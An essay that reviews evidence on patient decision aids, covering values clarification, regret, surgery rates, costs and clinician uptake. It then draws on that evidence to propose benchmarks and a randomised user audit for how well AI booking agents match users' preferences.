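A decision aid can improve people's choices without making them feel clearer about their values. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested an aid with an exercise in which people repeatedly choose between options, and each new question depends on their earlier answers. The exercise improved the fit between values and choices, but people felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted. In the survey by Sepucha and colleagues, women whose treatment matched their goals were no more confident than the others (9.12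 against 9.07 out of 10).

Most patients also rate their own decisions very highly. Resnicow, Abrahamse and colleagues (2014), in *Development and psychometric properties of a brief measure of subjective decision quality*, asked 320 women with breast cancer about regret, satisfaction, and whether they had had enough information, time and involvement. Between 70 and 89 per cent gave the best possible answer to each question, which leaves little room to detect improvement. They also cite research showing that how informed people feel is often only weakly related to what they know. Star ratings collected after each booking an AI agent makes would probably have the same faults.

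Regret is also hard to use as a measure, because a patient who never hears about the alternative has nothing to regret. Susan's regret came from talking to a friend. Better information could therefore increase regret in some people while sparing others a bad decision. The review found no difference in regret, but that doesn't prove decision aids have no effect on it. When the reviewers left out five trials with a high risk of bias, regret was 2.6 points lower with an aid, and the margin of error only just excluded zero.

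### Fewer operations

Health services have often hoped that informed patients would choose less surgery. The 2017 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* combined 18 randomised trials with 3,844 people and found that those given a decision aid were 0.86 times as likely to have major elective surgery as those who weren't, with a margin of error from 0.75 to 1.00. At that ratio, if 30 people in 100 would otherwise have had an operation, about 26 would have one with a decision aid.

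A trial with 343 patients considering a hip or knee replacement found a similar effect. According to *Impact of patient decision aids on appropriate and timely access* (2015), 73.2 per cent of patients who received an aid had surgery, compared with 80.5 per cent of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Surgeons of patients in the aid group also received a report on each patient's preferences. More patients in the aid group made a good-quality decision (56.1 against 44.5 per cent), but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

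The drop in surgery was much larger at Group Health in Washington state. *Introducing decision aids may lower surgery for arthritis* (2012), from Group Health Research Institute, reports on 9,515 patients before and after the organisation introduced its videos. Knee replacements fell by 38 per cent and hip replacements by 26 per cent, compared with a relative fall of 9 per cent in the randomised trial.

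The videos can't easily explain a fall of that size. They reached only 28 per cent of eligible patients with knee arthritis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *shared decision making lowers elective surgery rates costs*. Even if every viewer had decided against surgery, operations would have fallen by only 28 per cent, assuming viewers were otherwise as likely as other patients to have it.

*Decision aids for benign prostatic hyperplasia and prostate cancer*, the study of Group Health's prostate patients, raises the same problem. Among men who had already taken drugs for an enlarged prostate, 12.1 per cent had a procedure in the earlier period. At that rate, 97 of the 800 men in the later period would have had one, but only 68 did. If the 179 men who received the video were typical, only about 22 of them would have had a procedure without it, so the video couldn't have prevented all 29 of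 the procedures that make up the difference.

Men who received the video had procedures 2.8 times as often as those who didn't. The researchers think urologists mainly ordered it for men they already considered candidates for surgery. If so, those men weren't typical, and the video could have prevented more procedures than this arithmetic allows. But the researchers credit the whole programme, which required urology staff to watch the videos, attend meetings and review monthly figures on surgery. The programme may have influenced the surgeons more than the patients. The researchers also acknowledge that the economy and attitudes to prostate treatment were changing at the time.

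A lower rate of surgery reflects better decisions only if the people who avoided an operation were those who didn't want one once they were informed.

### Costs and financial interests

Group Health also reported that the cost of care fell by 12 per cent for patients with knee arthritis and 21 per cent for those with hip arthritis. *Surgeons decrease joint replacement rates, costs* notes that both figures are geometric means, which give less weight to very expensive patients than ordinary averages do. If three patients cost $1,000, $1,000 and $64,000, halving the cost of the first two reduces the geometric mean by 37 per cent, from $4,000 to about $2,520, but reduces the total bill by only 1.5 per cent. In the prostate study, costs did not clearly change on either kind of average.

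*Does the use of patient decision aids lead to cost savings?* (2020) reviewed 22 studies. Twelve reported savings of $10 to $81,156, and ten did not. The reviewers judged the economic analyses too weak to show that decision aids save money.

Several advocates have declared a financial interest. The non-profit Informed Medical Decisions Foundation developed Group Health's videos with Health Dialog, a company that sold them, and both helped to fund their introduction. The foundation gave salary support to two of the prostate study's researchers, and to Karen Sepucha and one of her co-authors on the 2012 survey. The prostate paper also discloses that the programme could save Group Health money. These interests don't make the findings wrong, and the same paper reported no savings, but they are a reason to give more weight to randomised trials and to replication by researchers with no financial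 interest.

### Getting clinicians to share decisions

A decision aid does little good if doctors don't hand it out. Group Health's urologists doubted the accuracy of the videos. The prostate study also cites research in which clinicians said that they lacked the time, that they already shared decisions well or that patients couldn't cope with the information. Millenson's *As Shared Decision-Making Ails, AI May Save This Human Interaction* quotes a group of specialists who acknowledge that many doctors still regard "Let's do this option, sound OK?" as a shared decision.

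Cochrane's *A review of activities to help healthcare professionals share decisions about care* covers 87 studies of ways to increase shared decision-making, including training, reminders and leaflets. The studies involved 45,641 patients and 3,113 professionals. The reviewers could not say with any confidence which of these methods work.

The results depended heavily on who did the scoring. In six studies, outside observers scored clinicians who received training or similar measures 0.70 standard deviations higher than clinicians who carried on as usual. If scores follow a bell curve, the average clinician who received these measures did better than about 76 per cent of those who didn't. In five studies where patients did the scoring, the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations.

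The observers and patients mostly judged different consultations, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But an observer with a checklist can give a doctor credit for steps that the patient doesn't experience as a choice, such as the neurologist's open question about steroids. Patients may also give top marks to any friendly doctor, which would hide a real improvement. A language model that grades an agent's conversations is also an outside observer, so developers should check its grades against users' own answers.

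A recent Danish trial had a disappointing result by either standard. Pedersen, Lindberg-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, randomly assigned ten surgeons to use a booklet during consultations and ten to carry on as usual. The booklet group also attended a three-hour course that included the three-talk model. The analysis covered 581 patients with severe arthritis of the hip or knee. A decision counted as good if the patient scored above 60 per cent on five factual questions and had a treatment that matched their preference.

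By this measure, 43 per cent of the booklet group and 44 per cent of the usual-care group made a good decision. In both groups, 58 per cent passed the knowledge test. Similar shares of the two groups (35 and 32 per cent) gave their surgeons top marks for involving them. The margin of error for the main result, a ratio of 0.7 to 1.2, is compatible with a modest benefit but not with one close to the 1.75 in the Cochrane review.

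The booklet was meant to guide the conversation, not to be studied alone, which may be why patients who received it learned no more than the others. The measure could also hide a benefit, because it counted anyone who was unsure what they wanted as a mismatch, even if they had good reason to hesitate. The groups may also have differed from the start, since the surgeons helped recruit their own patients. After six months, 79 per cent of the booklet group and 88 per cent of the usual-care group had had surgery, though this difference could be due to chance.

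### What agent benchmarks score

Tests of AI agents measure only some of these outcomes. COSHOP and ADAPT score how well an agent serves a simulated user's preferences, and the REVOIR experiments also counted the questions asked. PrefIx uses language models to grade the whole conversation.

These tests have an advantage over any medical trial because the developers write down each simulated user's preferences in advance and can score a match exactly. But the simulated users don't misremember the refund rules, feel pressure to agree or change what they want halfway through. A simpler test that checks only whether the agent completed a valid booking would miss preference misdiagnosis, just as Susan's mastectomy would count as a success if judged only by whether the surgery was done properly.

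### A small trial with an audit

A developer could measure much of what is missing with a modest trial on real users. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 preference-sensitive bookings in a month, all within limits its users have set, and plans to make 9,000 of them without asking. The developer picks 800 of those 9,000 at random, each for a different user. For a randomly chosen half of the 800, the agent books as planned, and for the other half it explains the options and asks first. Without random assignment, asking might look harmful merely because agents tend to ask about the hardest decisions.

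Within a day, while users can still cancel many of the bookings, an auditor contacts all 800. The auditor first asks what would happen if the user cancelled the ticket, to test their knowledge, and then sends a message such as this:

> On Monday you could have had either of these tickets to Vienna:
>
> - £160, refundable until the day before
> - £120, with no changes or refunds
>
> Based only on what you knew on Monday about your plans, which would you have wanted? You can also say that you don't mind, or that you wanted neither.

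The auditor varies the order of the options and doesn't mention which ticket the agent bought. The reference to Monday matters because a traveller whose meeting was cancelled on Tuesday will naturally wish for a refundable ticket. The results might look like this, counting "I don't mind" as a match:

| Measure | Agent acted on its guess (400 users) | Agent asked first (400 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Knew whether the ticket was refundable | 140 (35%) | 300 (75%) |
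| Would have wanted the ticket they got | 336 (84%) | 368 (92%) |
| Mismatches found too late to undo | 12 | 5 |
| Average time spent on questions | 0 seconds | 25 seconds |

Asking raises the match rate by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. At 25 seconds per user, users spend about five minutes answering questions for each mismatch avoided (25 / 0.08 ≈ 312 seconds). That seems reasonable for a flight but not for a choice between tea and coffee. If the agent acted on its guess in all 9,000 cases, about 1,440 users would get a ticket they wouldn't have wanted, and the agent would log every one as a completed booking.

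As with the surrogates' guesses, the developer should compare the 84 per cent with the score from always buying the more popular ticket, and report the match rate among users who wanted the less popular one. Asking 50 users the same question a week later would show how consistent their answers are, and so how much improvement above 92 per cent is possible.

Missing replies are a bigger problem for the audit. In the survey by Sepucha and colleagues, 60 per cent of patients replied, and those who did were more likely to be white than those who didn't. Suppose that only 240 of the 400 users in the first group reply and that 202 of them, again 84 per cent, would have wanted their ticket. Because the views of the other 160 are unknown, the true share among all 400 could be anywhere from 50.5 to 90.5 per cent. The developer should therefore keep the audit short and follow up with people who don't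 answer before auditing any more bookings.
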